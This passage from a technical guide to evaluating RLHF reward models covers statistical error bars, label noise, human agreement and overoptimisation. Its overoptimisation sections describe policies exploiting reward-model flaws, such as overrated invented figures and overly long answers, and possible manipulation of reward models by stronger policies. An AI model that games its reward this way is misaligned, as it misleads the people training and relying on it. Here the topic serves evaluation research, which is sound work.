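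The prompt-blind baseline comes in two versions that measure different things. In the first, the tester trains a small classifier on the answers alone and tests it on new prompts. Its accuracy shows how much of the labelling can be predicted without the prompt. *Style over Substance* (2026) did something similar for a test in which judges compare descriptions of emotions. A probe given only the answers' lengths scored 56.1, one given only which system wrote each answer scored 65.5, and one given both scored 65.8. A fine-tuned language model given the text scored only slightly higher, at 66.5. The systems' win rates ranged from 32 to 79 percent, and a simple word-based classifier could identify which system wrote an answer 99.5 percent of the time. A judge could therefore do well by recognising the system. Matching the answers for length hardly changed the result, so the length rule alone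 would not have revealed the problem.

Formatting can also reveal the label. Wang and colleagues point out in their HelpSteer3-Preference paper that chosen answers to RewardBench's mathematics prompts put the result in a box, while rejected ones put it after the heading "# Answer". A classifier could learn this difference from a few examples without seeing the question.

The second version, like the earlier check with random prompts, tests how much a particular reward model uses the prompt. The tester replaces every prompt with a fixed instruction such as "Please respond.", one of those Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used, and counts how often the model still prefers the chosen answer. If accuracy falls only from 78 to 74 percent, the model could have ranked most of these pairs without the question. The model is not necessarily at fault, because the test may have too many easy pairs.

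A fixed instruction is also an unusual input, so it may affect the scores for unrelated reasons. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) describes a milder change for mathematics problems, which alters the numbers in the question but keeps the solution the same. This normally makes the solution wrong, so a model that uses the question should give it a lower score.

### The prompt as the unit of sampling

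Suppose a test has 400 prompts with three pairs each, and the reward model ranks 78 percent of the 1,200 pairs correctly. The standard error is the typical amount by which this accuracy would vary if the tester repeated the test with new prompts. If all 1,200 pairs were independent, it would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.78\times0.22}{1200}}=0.012,$$

or 1.2 percentage points. But pairs from the same prompt are usually not independent. If a reward model misunderstands a question about tax, it may get all three pairs wrong, and in a best-of-four test all three pairs share the same correct answer.

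The within-prompt correlation $\rho$ measures how strongly the results for pairs from one prompt go together. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the model always gets all of a prompt's pairs right or all of them wrong. For $n$ prompts with $m$ pairs each and an accuracy of $p$, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{nm}\,\big(1+(m-1)\rho\big)}.$$

Statisticians call the factor $1+(m-1)\rho$ the design effect. With $m=3$ pairs and a correlation of $\rho=0.5$, it is 2, so the standard error rises by a factor of $\sqrt2$ to 1.7 points. The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 3.3 points, on each side. The 1,200 pairs carry as much information as 600 independent ones.

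The tester doesn't need to know $\rho$ to get this result. If every prompt has the same number of pairs, the tester can calculate the accuracy on each prompt, take the standard deviation of those 400 accuracies and divide it by $\sqrt{400}$. If the number of pairs varies, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a more general formula for these clustered standard errors.

Ignoring the grouping can make a result look far more precise than it is. Miller tested Anthropic's models on MGSM, which has 250 math questions, each in ten languages, and found a clustered standard error of 1.62 points, compared with 0.86 from the naive formula. Under the design effect formula, these figures imply a correlation of about 0.28 between translations of the same question. On DROP, where about 16 questions share each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the naive one.

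Correlations between problems from the same source vary too much from test to test to guess. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured a correlation of 0.74 for school mathematics problems written from the same template with different names and numbers, but only about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same code repository.

Correlations can also be negative. In the prompt-swap test, a reward model that ignores the prompt always gets one of the two pairs right and the other wrong, so the correlation is −1 and the design effect is zero. The naive formula then overstates the uncertainty.

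Paraphrases need the same treatment. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) tests one tendency of a model with 30 questions, each asked in six wordings. The analysis treats the resulting 180 items as 30 independent units and estimates uncertainty by bootstrapping whole questions. The bootstrap draws a new set of questions at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the result. This is done thousands of times, and the spread of the results estimates the uncertainty. For a reward model test, the tester would draw whole prompts with all their pairs and paraphrases attached.

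Sometimes the independent unit is larger than a prompt. If a language model wrote 400 prompts from ten templates, the test has closer to ten independent units than 400. In Qiu's experiment, repeated tests of the same language model had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, 95 percent intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only 51 percent of the time. A bootstrap over templates raised that only to 85 percent, because ten templates are too few to show how much templates differ. It worked better to estimate the correlation within templates from a separate set of questions and multiply the naive interval's width by the square root of the design effect.

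### How many prompts to use

The table shows how far the 95 percent interval extends on each side of the measured accuracy for a model that ranks 80 percent of pairs correctly.

| Prompts | One pair per prompt | Three pairs per prompt, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.8 points | 6.4 points |
| 400 | 3.9 points | 3.2 points |
| 1,600 | 2.0 points | 1.6 points |

Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many prompts. Adding more pairs to the same prompts helps much less. Two more pairs per prompt would narrow the interval by 18 percent here, and no number of added pairs could narrow it by more than 29 percent. When new prompts are available, the tester should generally spend the labelling budget on them.

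Sample size limits what a test can show about each domain even when the overall figure is precise. In the earlier example of weighting three domains by their share of use, medical questions made up 5 percent of use and accuracy on them was 60 percent. A test of 400 prompts in those proportions has only 20 medical prompts, and the interval for them is about 21 points either way. If $w_k$ is a domain's share of use and $\mathrm{SE}_k$ its standard error, the weighted average has a standard error of

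$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\sum_k w_k^2\,\mathrm{SE}_k^2}.$$

In this example the standard error is 2.2 points. A plain average of the three domains would have a standard error of 3.9 points, because the 20 medical prompts would then count for a third of the result.

These intervals assume that accuracy over repeated samples follows a normal distribution, which is a poor approximation for small tests and for accuracies near 0 or 100 percent. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with 100 independent questions and true accuracies spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. Normal 95 percent intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5 percent of the time. A Wilson or Bayesian interval is therefore safer with fewer than a few hundred items. For 98 correct rankings out of 100, the normal interval runs from 95.3 to an impossible 100.7 percent, while the Wilson interval runs from 93.0 to 99.4 percent. At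 80 percent accuracy on 400 prompts, their endpoints differ by only about 0.3 percentage points. The exact interval is wider, so it is worth using only if the tester needs guaranteed coverage.

All of these alternatives assume independent results, so they don't solve the problem of several pairs per prompt. For small grouped tests, Bowyer and colleagues use a Bayesian model in which each group of questions has its own accuracy $\theta_t$, drawn from a distribution around the overall accuracy $\theta$:

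$$\theta_t\sim\mathrm{Beta}\big(d\theta,\,d(1-\theta)\big).$$

A small $d$ means that groups differ widely. The method estimates $d$ and $\theta$ together. It was the only one simulated that had the right coverage at every sample size, but the simulated data came from the model that the method assumes, which favours it. A rougher alternative is to divide the number of pairs by the design effect and use the result, 600 in the worked example, as the sample size in the Wilson formula.

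### Comparing two reward models

Suppose reward models A and B rank one pair of answers for each of 400 prompts. Both are right on 280 prompts and both are wrong on 52. Only A is right on 40, and only B is right on 28, so A's accuracy is 80 percent and B's is 77 percent.

The 332 prompts on which they agree say nothing about which model is better. If the models were equally accurate, each of the other 68 prompts would favour A or B with equal probability. With $b$ prompts on which only A is right and $c$ on which only B is, the test statistic is

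$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}=\frac{40-28}{\sqrt{68}}\approx1.46.$$

This is below 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance. Two equally accurate models would show a gap of at least three points, in either direction, about 18 percent of the time. This calculation is called McNemar's test. Chandrahas's library evalci includes it, with an exact version for cases with fewer than 25 disagreements.

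The 95 percent interval for A's lead runs from −1 to 7 points. Treating the two accuracies as results from separate tests would have raised the standard error of the lead from 2.1 to 2.9 points. Pairing the models' results on each prompt reduces the error because some prompts are hard for both models, and pairing removes that shared variation. Even with pairing, a test would need about 1,500 prompts to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true three-point lead between models that disagree this often.

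Published reports often give accuracies but not results for each prompt. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of language models on tests of coding, mathematics and other skills. The standard error of the difference between two models was usually close to that of one model's accuracy. If the same holds for reward models, the table above is also a rough guide to differences between them. At 80 percent accuracy on 400 prompts, a lead of less than about four points could be chance. Two versions of the same reward model will often make more similar mistakes, so a smaller lead between them may be meaningful.

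A generative reward model adds another source of noise, because it may rank the same pair differently from one run to the next. The tester can run it several times on each pair and use the share of correct rankings as that pair's result. Miller gives an example in which questions range evenly from impossible to trivial. In that example, two runs cut the variance by a third and four runs cut it by half, but more runs can never cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Wang found that in comparisons of two models, the noise between runs was typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions, so averaging over runs can make a comparison much more sensitive. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, just to reduce this noise, because that changes the model under test.

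Training also adds noise. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski retrained their reward models with the same settings, the new versions agreed with the originals on only 81 to 85 percent of pairs. Models A and B agree on 83 percent, so they differ no more than two training runs of the same method might. Even a significant lead would show only that this copy of A is better than this copy of B. To claim that A's training method is better, developers need several training runs of each method. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used five per method, and their bootstrap resampled training runs as well as prompts.

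### Picking the best of many

Ten reward models give 45 pairwise comparisons. If all ten were equally accurate, about two comparisons would show a significant difference at the 5 percent level by chance. Testing only the gap between first and second place doesn't avoid the problem, because the tester chose those two models after seeing the results.

Holm's method corrects for making 45 comparisons. The tester sorts the p-values, which measure how easily chance could produce each difference, from smallest to largest. The smallest must be below 0.05/45, the next below 0.05/44, and so on, and the tester stops at the first failure. To pass the first step, a lead with a standard error of 2.1 points must be about 6.7 points, compared with 4.0 for a single planned comparison.

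Chandrahas applied the correction to published scores of nine language models on MMLU, a knowledge test with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between models ranked next to each other were not statistically significant, including the 0.8-point gap between the top two. A paired test might have found more of the gaps significant, but it requires results for individual questions, which were not public. Most reward model tests are far smaller, so their rankings are less reliable.

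The correction doesn't remove the upward bias in the winner's own score, so the winner still needs a final test on unused prompts.

### How wrong labels change the result

If a share $e$ of the labels is wrong at random, a reward model with true accuracy $a$ will appear to have an accuracy of

$$a_{\text{obs}}=a(1-e)+(1-a)e=e+a(1-2e).$$

The first term counts pairs on which the model and the label are both right, and the second counts pairs on which both are wrong. If 25 percent of labels are wrong, a model that is truly 90 percent accurate agrees with the label on 70 percent of pairs, 67.5 percent where both are right and 2.5 percent where both are wrong. A perfect model would score 75 percent, and a model that guesses at random would score 50 percent.

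Label errors also shrink the measured differences between models. With 25 percent of labels wrong, a true lead of ten points is measured as five, and the tester needs at least four times as many prompts to detect it.

Solving the equation for $a$ corrects the estimate:

$$a=\frac{a_{\text{obs}}-e}{1-2e}.$$

Label errors shrink the differences, and the correction widens the interval by the same factor. On 400 prompts, the interval is about 4.5 points either way for an observed accuracy of 70 percent, and 9 points either way for the corrected accuracy of 90 percent. The corrected accuracy is also sensitive to $e$. It would be 83 percent if 20 percent of the labels were wrong instead of 25.

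The formula also assumes that the labels' errors are independent of the model's. Labellers in a hurry may choose the longer answer, and the reward model may also score it higher. The 90 percent model's measured accuracy is 85 percent if every pair it gets wrong also has a wrong label, and 65 percent if none of them does. Shared biases can therefore hide the fault that a test of detail against length is meant to find.

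To estimate $e$, the tester can have careful experts relabel a random sample of pairs. To find wrong labels rather than count them, the best pairs to recheck are those that several good models get wrong. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) reports such a check on RewardBench. Three doctoral students in language processing judged the same 50 items, taken from those that the paper's ten best models missed most often. The majority agreed with the original label on 98 percent of the items, so nearly all of these misses were the models' mistakes.

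Labels based on how the answers were produced are less reliable. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write legal documents at three intended levels of quality and asked practising lawyers to compare them in pairs. The lawyers preferred the document with the higher intended quality only 66.9 percent of the time. Combining about 51 comparisons per task gave an order much closer to the intended one, with an average rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement. The intended order was therefore mostly right, but a single lawyer's choice was weak evidence of it.

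### Human agreement and the ceiling on accuracy

Measured agreement depends on the task and on what each study compared:

| Task | What the figure compares | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| General requests (InstructGPT) | One labeller with another | 72.6% |
| Summaries of news articles | One labeller with another | 66.9% |
| Chinese legal answers (LegalRewardBench) | One person with another, ties allowed | 79% |
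| Legal documents (Yang and colleagues) | A lawyer with the intended order | 66.9% |
| RewardBench items that models often miss | A majority of three with the label | 98% |

For HelpSteer3-Preference, weighted kappa was about 0.90 for general, scientific and coding prompts and 0.86 for prompts in languages other than English. These figures look much better than most in the table, but weighted kappa penalizes small disagreements less than large ones, and the figures were calculated after the filtering described earlier.

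A reward model can agree with people more often than they agree with one another. Suppose that for every pair of answers, 84 percent of people prefer the same one. Two people chosen at random agree 0.84² + 0.16², or 73 percent, of the time, but a model that always picks the majority's answer agrees with a random person 84 percent of the time. Now suppose that people are unanimous on 45 percent of pairs and evenly split on the rest. Two people again agree about 73 percent of the time, but no model can agree with a random person more often than that. When each label comes from a single rater, an agreement rate like InstructGPT's therefore means that the highest possible score is between 73 and 84 percent. The tester needs several judgements of each pair to narrow this range.

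Without such figures, a low accuracy on human preferences is hard to interpret. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model from that year matched 61.7 percent of human preferences on English prompts, although it scored above 92 on RewardBench. Many RewardBench pairs have a definite error in one answer, whereas people comparing two ordinary answers may disagree because their tastes differ.

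Disagreement about taste and mistakes in labelling can produce the same agreement rate. If one answer contains a false claim that each labeller has a 16 percent chance of missing, taking the majority of three labellers raises the share of correct labels from 84 to 93 percent. If both answers are sound and 16 percent of readers prefer the shorter one, taking the majority only identifies the more popular answer more reliably, and the minority's preference is still genuine. The correction for label errors applies only to the first case, because it assumes that each pair has a true label that some people missed.

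Asking the same people again can help distinguish settled preferences from careless or arbitrary choices. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) distinguishes real preferences from answers people give only because the task demands one, preferences they make up on the spot, and effects of how the question is asked. People who have no preference tend to change their answers when asked again, and the paper recommends excluding such judgements or giving them less weight. Stable disagreements should stay in the data because they show how readers differ. Factual claims need separate checks, because someone who wrongly believes that basil belongs in the fridge will choose the false answer both times.

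## Whether held-out accuracy predicts results after training

A held-out test measures how accurately a reward model ranks answers a tester has already collected. Training searches for high-scoring answers, including kinds the starting policy almost never writes, and makes them more common. A reward model can therefore rank nearly every test pair correctly and still train a poor policy, if its few mistakes are large and training finds them.

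Suppose a reward model ranks answers to the basil question well, except that it greatly overrates answers full of invented figures, such as a storage temperature of exactly 17.3°C. The starting policy writes such an answer once in a thousand attempts. A test of 400 pairs drawn from the policy's answers would contain 0.8 such answers on average, so the flaw would lower measured accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points. Best-of-16 sampling would be fairly safe, because only 1.6 percent of sets of 16 would include such an answer. With best-of-1,000 sampling, the reward model would pick one 63 percent of the time, because that is how often a set of 1,000 would include at least one.

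Reinforcement learning can have the same effect without drawing 1,000 answers at once. The best policy under the penalised objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If the answers with invented figures score 5 points above all others and $\beta$ is 1, their share rises from 0.1 to 13 percent. If $\beta$ is 0.5, their share rises to 96 percent.

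### Overoptimisation

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For reward models, this effect is called overoptimisation, where the policy's scores keep rising while the quality of its answers falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure it systematically. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard because human judgements would have cost too much. The gold model labelled 100,000 answer pairs, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of them. When they optimised policies against the proxies, the gold model's scores for the resulting answers rose at first and later fell.

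The team described these curves using $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. For best-of-N sampling, the KL divergence is $\log N-(N-1)/N$. The gain in gold score is

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method. A larger $b$ means that the gains run out sooner. If $a=1$ and $b=0.2$, for example, best-of-N sampling gains 0.99 with 16 answers and 1.25 with 1,000, but only 1.16 with 60,000. The team chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

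Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than guessing. A larger policy gained less but did not overoptimise more. The KL penalty worked much like stopping early, because it limited how far the policy moved but didn't improve the gold score at a given distance. The team warns that the KL penalty result may depend on the training settings.

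They also examined whether proxies with the same held-out loss withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of their size and amount of training data. They found weak evidence that this is so. Held-out results are therefore somewhat informative about robustness, at least among reward models of one family trained on labels from one source.

Gao and colleagues discuss several reasons why optimisation can achieve less than the proxy score suggests, including noise. If a proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise, choosing high-scoring answers partly means choosing answers with high noise. When both parts follow normal distributions with equal variance, the gold score rises by only half as much as the proxy score. This kind of noise slows progress but can't make the gold score fall. The gold score can fall when a pattern from the training data doesn't hold for the answers the policy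 moves towards. For instance, longer answers may be better throughout the training data but stop improving beyond the lengths found there. In other experiments, the team had seen optimised policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

The gold model is only a stand-in for people, and it may share some errors with the proxies. The team also expected stronger policies to be able to manipulate a reward model in ways that 2022 policies could not, in which case the formulas might no longer hold.

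*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports similar overoptimisation curves for policies trained with DPO and related methods. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these policies' win rates, as judged by GPT-4. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline in win rates and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

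$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ is the KL divergence that developers allow. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, further optimisation brings no more real gain and risks doing harm. Data helps slowly: going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, so the achievable gain rises by only 41 percent. Doubling the data justifies raising $K$ by about 0.7.

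The experiments used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. On 128 new prompts, the square-root formula explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in peak gain when the labels had no noise. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the evidence for diminishing returns is stronger than for the exact formula. The experiments used best-of-N sampling and a reweighting of sampled answers that approximates reinforcement learning, but they didn't use human labels or train a policy.

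### Predicting best-of-N results

Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 partly to predict how useful a reward model will be. To check this, they had Tülu 3 8B SFT, a language model that had not yet gone through preference training, write 16 answers to each prompt from seven evaluations of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. Each of 113 reward models then picked the answer it scored highest. A reward model's RewardBench 2 score had a correlation of 0.87 with the average result of its picks. The factuality section was the best single predictor, and the mathematics section was especially informative about results in mathematics and coding.

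The team deliberately chose a fairly weak language model to write the answers. Stronger models got so many of their 16 answers right that it mattered less which one was picked, and the evaluations then stopped correlating even with one another. The 0.87 therefore comes from a setting where choosing well makes a large difference.

The 113 reward models also ranged widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. The team lists results for nine decent reward models that it later used for reinforcement learning. Among them, the correlation with best-of-16 results is 0.72, and it falls to about 0.35 without the weakest one. The benchmark is therefore probably much less useful for choosing between several good reward models than the 0.87 correlation suggests.

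*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares a pairwise test with a best-of-N test on the same material. In the best-of-N test, a reward model has to score one good answer above every answer on a list of worse ones. The benchmark uses real user requests from 49 kinds of situation, with answers from 14 language models and labels based on GPT-4's ratings. Accuracy averaged about 17.5 points lower on the best-of-N test and varied more between reward models.

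As with RewardBench 2, part of that drop is arithmetic. The best-of-N test generally predicted results better. Zhou and colleagues had scalar reward models pick the best of five answers to prompts from other benchmarks, then compared the models' ranking by those results with their rankings on RMB and the first RewardBench. Both RMB tests correlated positively with the results, while RewardBench correlated poorly. But picking the best of five is almost the same task as the best-of-N test, which favours that test. The team did not run reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't show which format predicts the results of that training better.

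### Predicting reinforcement learning results

Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models to train policies with PPO. Every run started from Tülu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine evaluations. For comparison, a version that its developers had trained with DPO scored 60.3. For each reward model, the team reported the best checkpoint from several training settings.

Nine of the reward models had RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5, and all nine produced policies that scored between 59.5 and 60.7. Within this range, a higher benchmark score did not visibly improve the policy. The benchmark did identify very poor reward models. Three that scored about 42, 22 and 6 produced policies that scored 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0. The lowest policy score is far below the starting policy's score. The team had reversed some of the training labels to produce such bad reward models.

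The other five reward models scored well on the benchmark but differed from the policy in their base model or training prompts, and all five did worse than the nine. The team trained the reward models in the rows below with the same learning rate and for one pass over the data. "Tülu" and "Skywork" are collections of preference pairs, and PPO used prompts from the Tülu collection. The last two columns cover different sets of evaluations, so their absolute values are not comparable.

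| Base of the reward model | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Both | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | 59.1 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Both | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |

Changing the base model from Tülu to Llama, with the data held fixed, lowered the policy's score by 5.9 points in one comparison and 3.9 in the other. Leaving out preference pairs with Tülu prompts lowered it by 1.9 points. Policy scores varied by about one point when the same recipe was repeated, so the effect of the base model is clear but the effect of the prompts is less certain. The reward model with the highest benchmark score improved the policy's score by only 0.4 points.

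The cause is unknown. Tülu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were both trained from Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in their later training. In the best-of-16 column, the Llama-based reward models did best at choosing among answers from the model that PPO started from, so they could evidently judge that model's answers, at least on those prompts. Their weakness may therefore appear only after PPO has changed the answers, which a test on the starting policy would miss.

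The team found the same pattern with accuracy benchmarks other than RewardBench 2. They advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own policy's base model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, studied the link between accuracy and training results in a more controlled setting. They trained ten reward models from one base model and randomly reversed a different share of the labels for each. Each model in turn served as the gold standard for the other nine, which gave 90 combinations. To measure what a policy $\pi$ trained on a proxy had lost, they compared it with a policy $\pi^*$ trained directly on the gold model:

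$$\text{share of the possible gain}=\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_0)}.$$

Here $J$ is the average gold score and $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. For example, if the starting policy scores 2.0, the policy trained on the gold model scores 5.0, and the policy trained on the proxy scores 3.5, then training on the proxy achieves half of the possible gain, and the shortfall is called regret.

The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and this outcome was 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for PPO. Proxies with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different policies. Rewording the test prompts also weakened the correlation for PPO, which is another reason to test on prompts like those used in training.

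### Policies judged by people

Developers could compare reward models by training a policy with each one and seeing which policy people prefer. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives reasons why this test is not fully decisive. Training is expensive and noisy, and the result depends on the algorithm, the amount of computing power and many other settings. Human approval is used for both training and testing, so any flaw in it affects both.

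*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* nevertheless reports such an experiment, run with nine reward models to validate the paper's benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). Llama 3.1 8B Instruct generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, most of them from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers from two models. For each prompt, the answer a reward model ranked highest was the chosen answer. The rejected answer came from a randomly selected position in that model's ranking, and the position was the same for all nine models. One policy was then trained with DPO on each reward model's pairs.

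Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the nine policies and three unmodified Llama models over six days in September 2024, casting 12,190 votes. These are some of the resulting scores, each with a 95 percent interval of about 10 points either way:

| Reward model used for training | Arena score | Change from the starting policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | +38 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | +31 |
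| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | +26 |
| None (the starting policy) | 1178 | 0 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | −2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | −5 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | −6 |

The policy in the top row would win about 56 percent of direct comparisons with the policy in the bottom row. Four of the nine reward models, including both Skywork models, produced policies no better than the starting one.

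Pairwise accuracy on human preferences predicted these scores best, with a correlation of 0.77. Other measures tested whether a reward model put 20 well-known language models in the same order as people did. Two of these, the Spearman and Kendall rank correlations, were almost unrelated to the scores. A reward model can rank the language models correctly on average while misjudging many individual answers, and training depends on the individual answers. Accuracy on problems with a checkable solution also predicted the scores, but less well.

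A reward model's accuracy on its weakest categories predicted results after training better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. The team suggests this is because a policy can exploit a weakness in any one category. This is another reason to report accuracy separately for each category.

Scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with the outcome. The team had picked popular reward models that did well on that benchmark, so their scores covered a narrow range and small differences between them could easily be misleading. The negative correlation among these nine top models shows that the benchmark could no longer help developers choose among the best models, and that some may have become better at the benchmark than at judging answers. It doesn't mean that a higher RewardBench score is harmful in general.

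Nine reward models are also too few to estimate the correlation precisely. The 95 percent interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the team found this predictor by comparing many metrics and categories, which tends to overstate the correlation of the best one. The human preference test, the final votes and most of the training prompts all came from Chatbot Arena. This shared source probably helped the prediction, and a developer can get a similar match by drawing test prompts from the intended use.

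DPO may also have made the results of training easier to predict. Each reward model ranked a fixed set of answers from the starting policy, so training couldn't find new answers that the reward model overrated. PPO can find such answers, and Malik and colleagues found a much weaker link between held-out accuracy and results after PPO training.

### Accurate rankings with almost equal scores

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) shows that a policy can learn very slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model if that model gives nearly the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to write. Razin, Wang and colleagues measure this spread with reward variance, which is the variance of the scores across a policy's answers to one prompt.

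Suppose a policy writes three answers to the basil question, each a third of the time. Their true qualities are 1, 0.5 and 0.

| Answer | True quality | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.0 | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| Fair | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.0 |
| Poor | 0.0 | 0.48 | 0.2 |

Model A ranks all three pairs correctly. Model B misranks one, putting the poor answer above the fair one. But A's scores have a variance of about 0.0003, compared with about 0.19 for B's.

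In a simple policy with one adjustable number (a logit) for each answer, the gradient for an answer is its probability times the difference between its score and the average score. For the good answer, this is 1/3 × 0.02 = 0.007 under model A and 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.2 under model B. After one training step of size 1, the policy's average true quality rises from 0.5 to 0.502 with A and to 0.547 with B, so model B, though less accurate, produces about 21 times as much improvement.

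Multiplying all of A's scores by 30 would solve the problem in this example. In practice, developers often put reward models on a common scale using a broad range of answers. Model A might give very low scores to bad answers that this policy never writes, so the overall spread of its scores would look normal even though it barely separates the answers the policy does write. Another policy might write those bad answers often and learn quickly from A, so the best reward model depends on the policy.

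Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount. The bound is inversely proportional to the cube root of the average variance, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the bound ten times as long. It applies to improvement in true quality as well as in the reward model's own score.

They tested the idea by training a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using the reward model ArmoRM as the gold standard. Five proxy reward models differed in how many of their training prompts had answers from the policy itself. The remaining prompts had answers from other language models. A sixth reward model ranked answers exactly as ArmoRM did but had compressed scores.

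| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Exact ranking, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training with the perfectly accurate model, whose scores were compressed, raised the gold score significantly more slowly than training with the less accurate ones. After one pass over the prompts, the gain in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. Its correlation with the average of variance and accuracy was 0.94. The negative correlation comes from a small set of reward models that includes one built to be accurate but to raise the gold score slowly, so it is not evidence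 that higher accuracy generally reduces the gain.

High variance isn't enough to guarantee good results either. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but its rankings were inaccurate and the gold score did not rise as much. Accuracy also matters more in long runs, where policies trained on inaccurate reward models stopped improving sooner and sometimes got worse. For best-of-N sampling, the size of the gaps between scores doesn't matter, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

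### Whether the test answers should come from the policy

The table above also gives a reason to test on answers from the policy that developers intend to train. Of the five proxies, the one trained only on other models' answers was the most accurate on such answers and the least accurate on the policy's own. A standard benchmark would have ranked it first. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this pattern of accuracy trained policies poorly and tended to cause overoptimisation.

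Wen and colleagues found less support for testing on the policy's own answers. When they used these in place of the original RewardBench answers, the rank correlation with PPO results rose from 0.61 to 0.65, a difference within the noise. For best-of-N sampling, it fell from 0.75 to 0.64. The quality of the answers mattered more than which model wrote them. For PPO, the most informative pairs contained a very good answer and a middling one, probably because training moves the policy towards very good answers. For best-of-N sampling, pairs of middling and poor answers were more informative.

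The two experiments may disagree because their reward models had different faults. Reversing random labels makes a reward model worse on every kind of answer, so the source of the test answers should matter little. Training a reward model on answers from particular models leaves it inaccurate on some other kinds of answers, and only a test that includes those kinds can reveal the fault. Real reward models probably have this second fault, which favours testing on the policy's own answers, but the test set should include some of its best answers as well as typical ones.

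Wen and colleagues also found that more answers per prompt improved the prediction of results after training, even with the same number of labels. However, more prompts give a more precise estimate of accuracy. A sensible compromise is to label one pair of answers for most prompts and rank a larger group for some.

### Testing before and during training

These findings suggest a procedure for developers who plan to use a reward model in training:

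1. Write down the intended use, including the policy, the source of its prompts, the algorithm and roughly how far the policy will move.
2. Sample several answers to each held-out prompt from that policy, with the same settings as in training, and have people label pairs of them.
3. Calculate accuracy on those pairs, and the variance of the scores across each prompt's answers. Compare variances only between reward models on a common scale.
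4. Let the reward model pick the best of 1, 4, 16 and 64 answers, and have people compare each pick with a random answer from the same policy.
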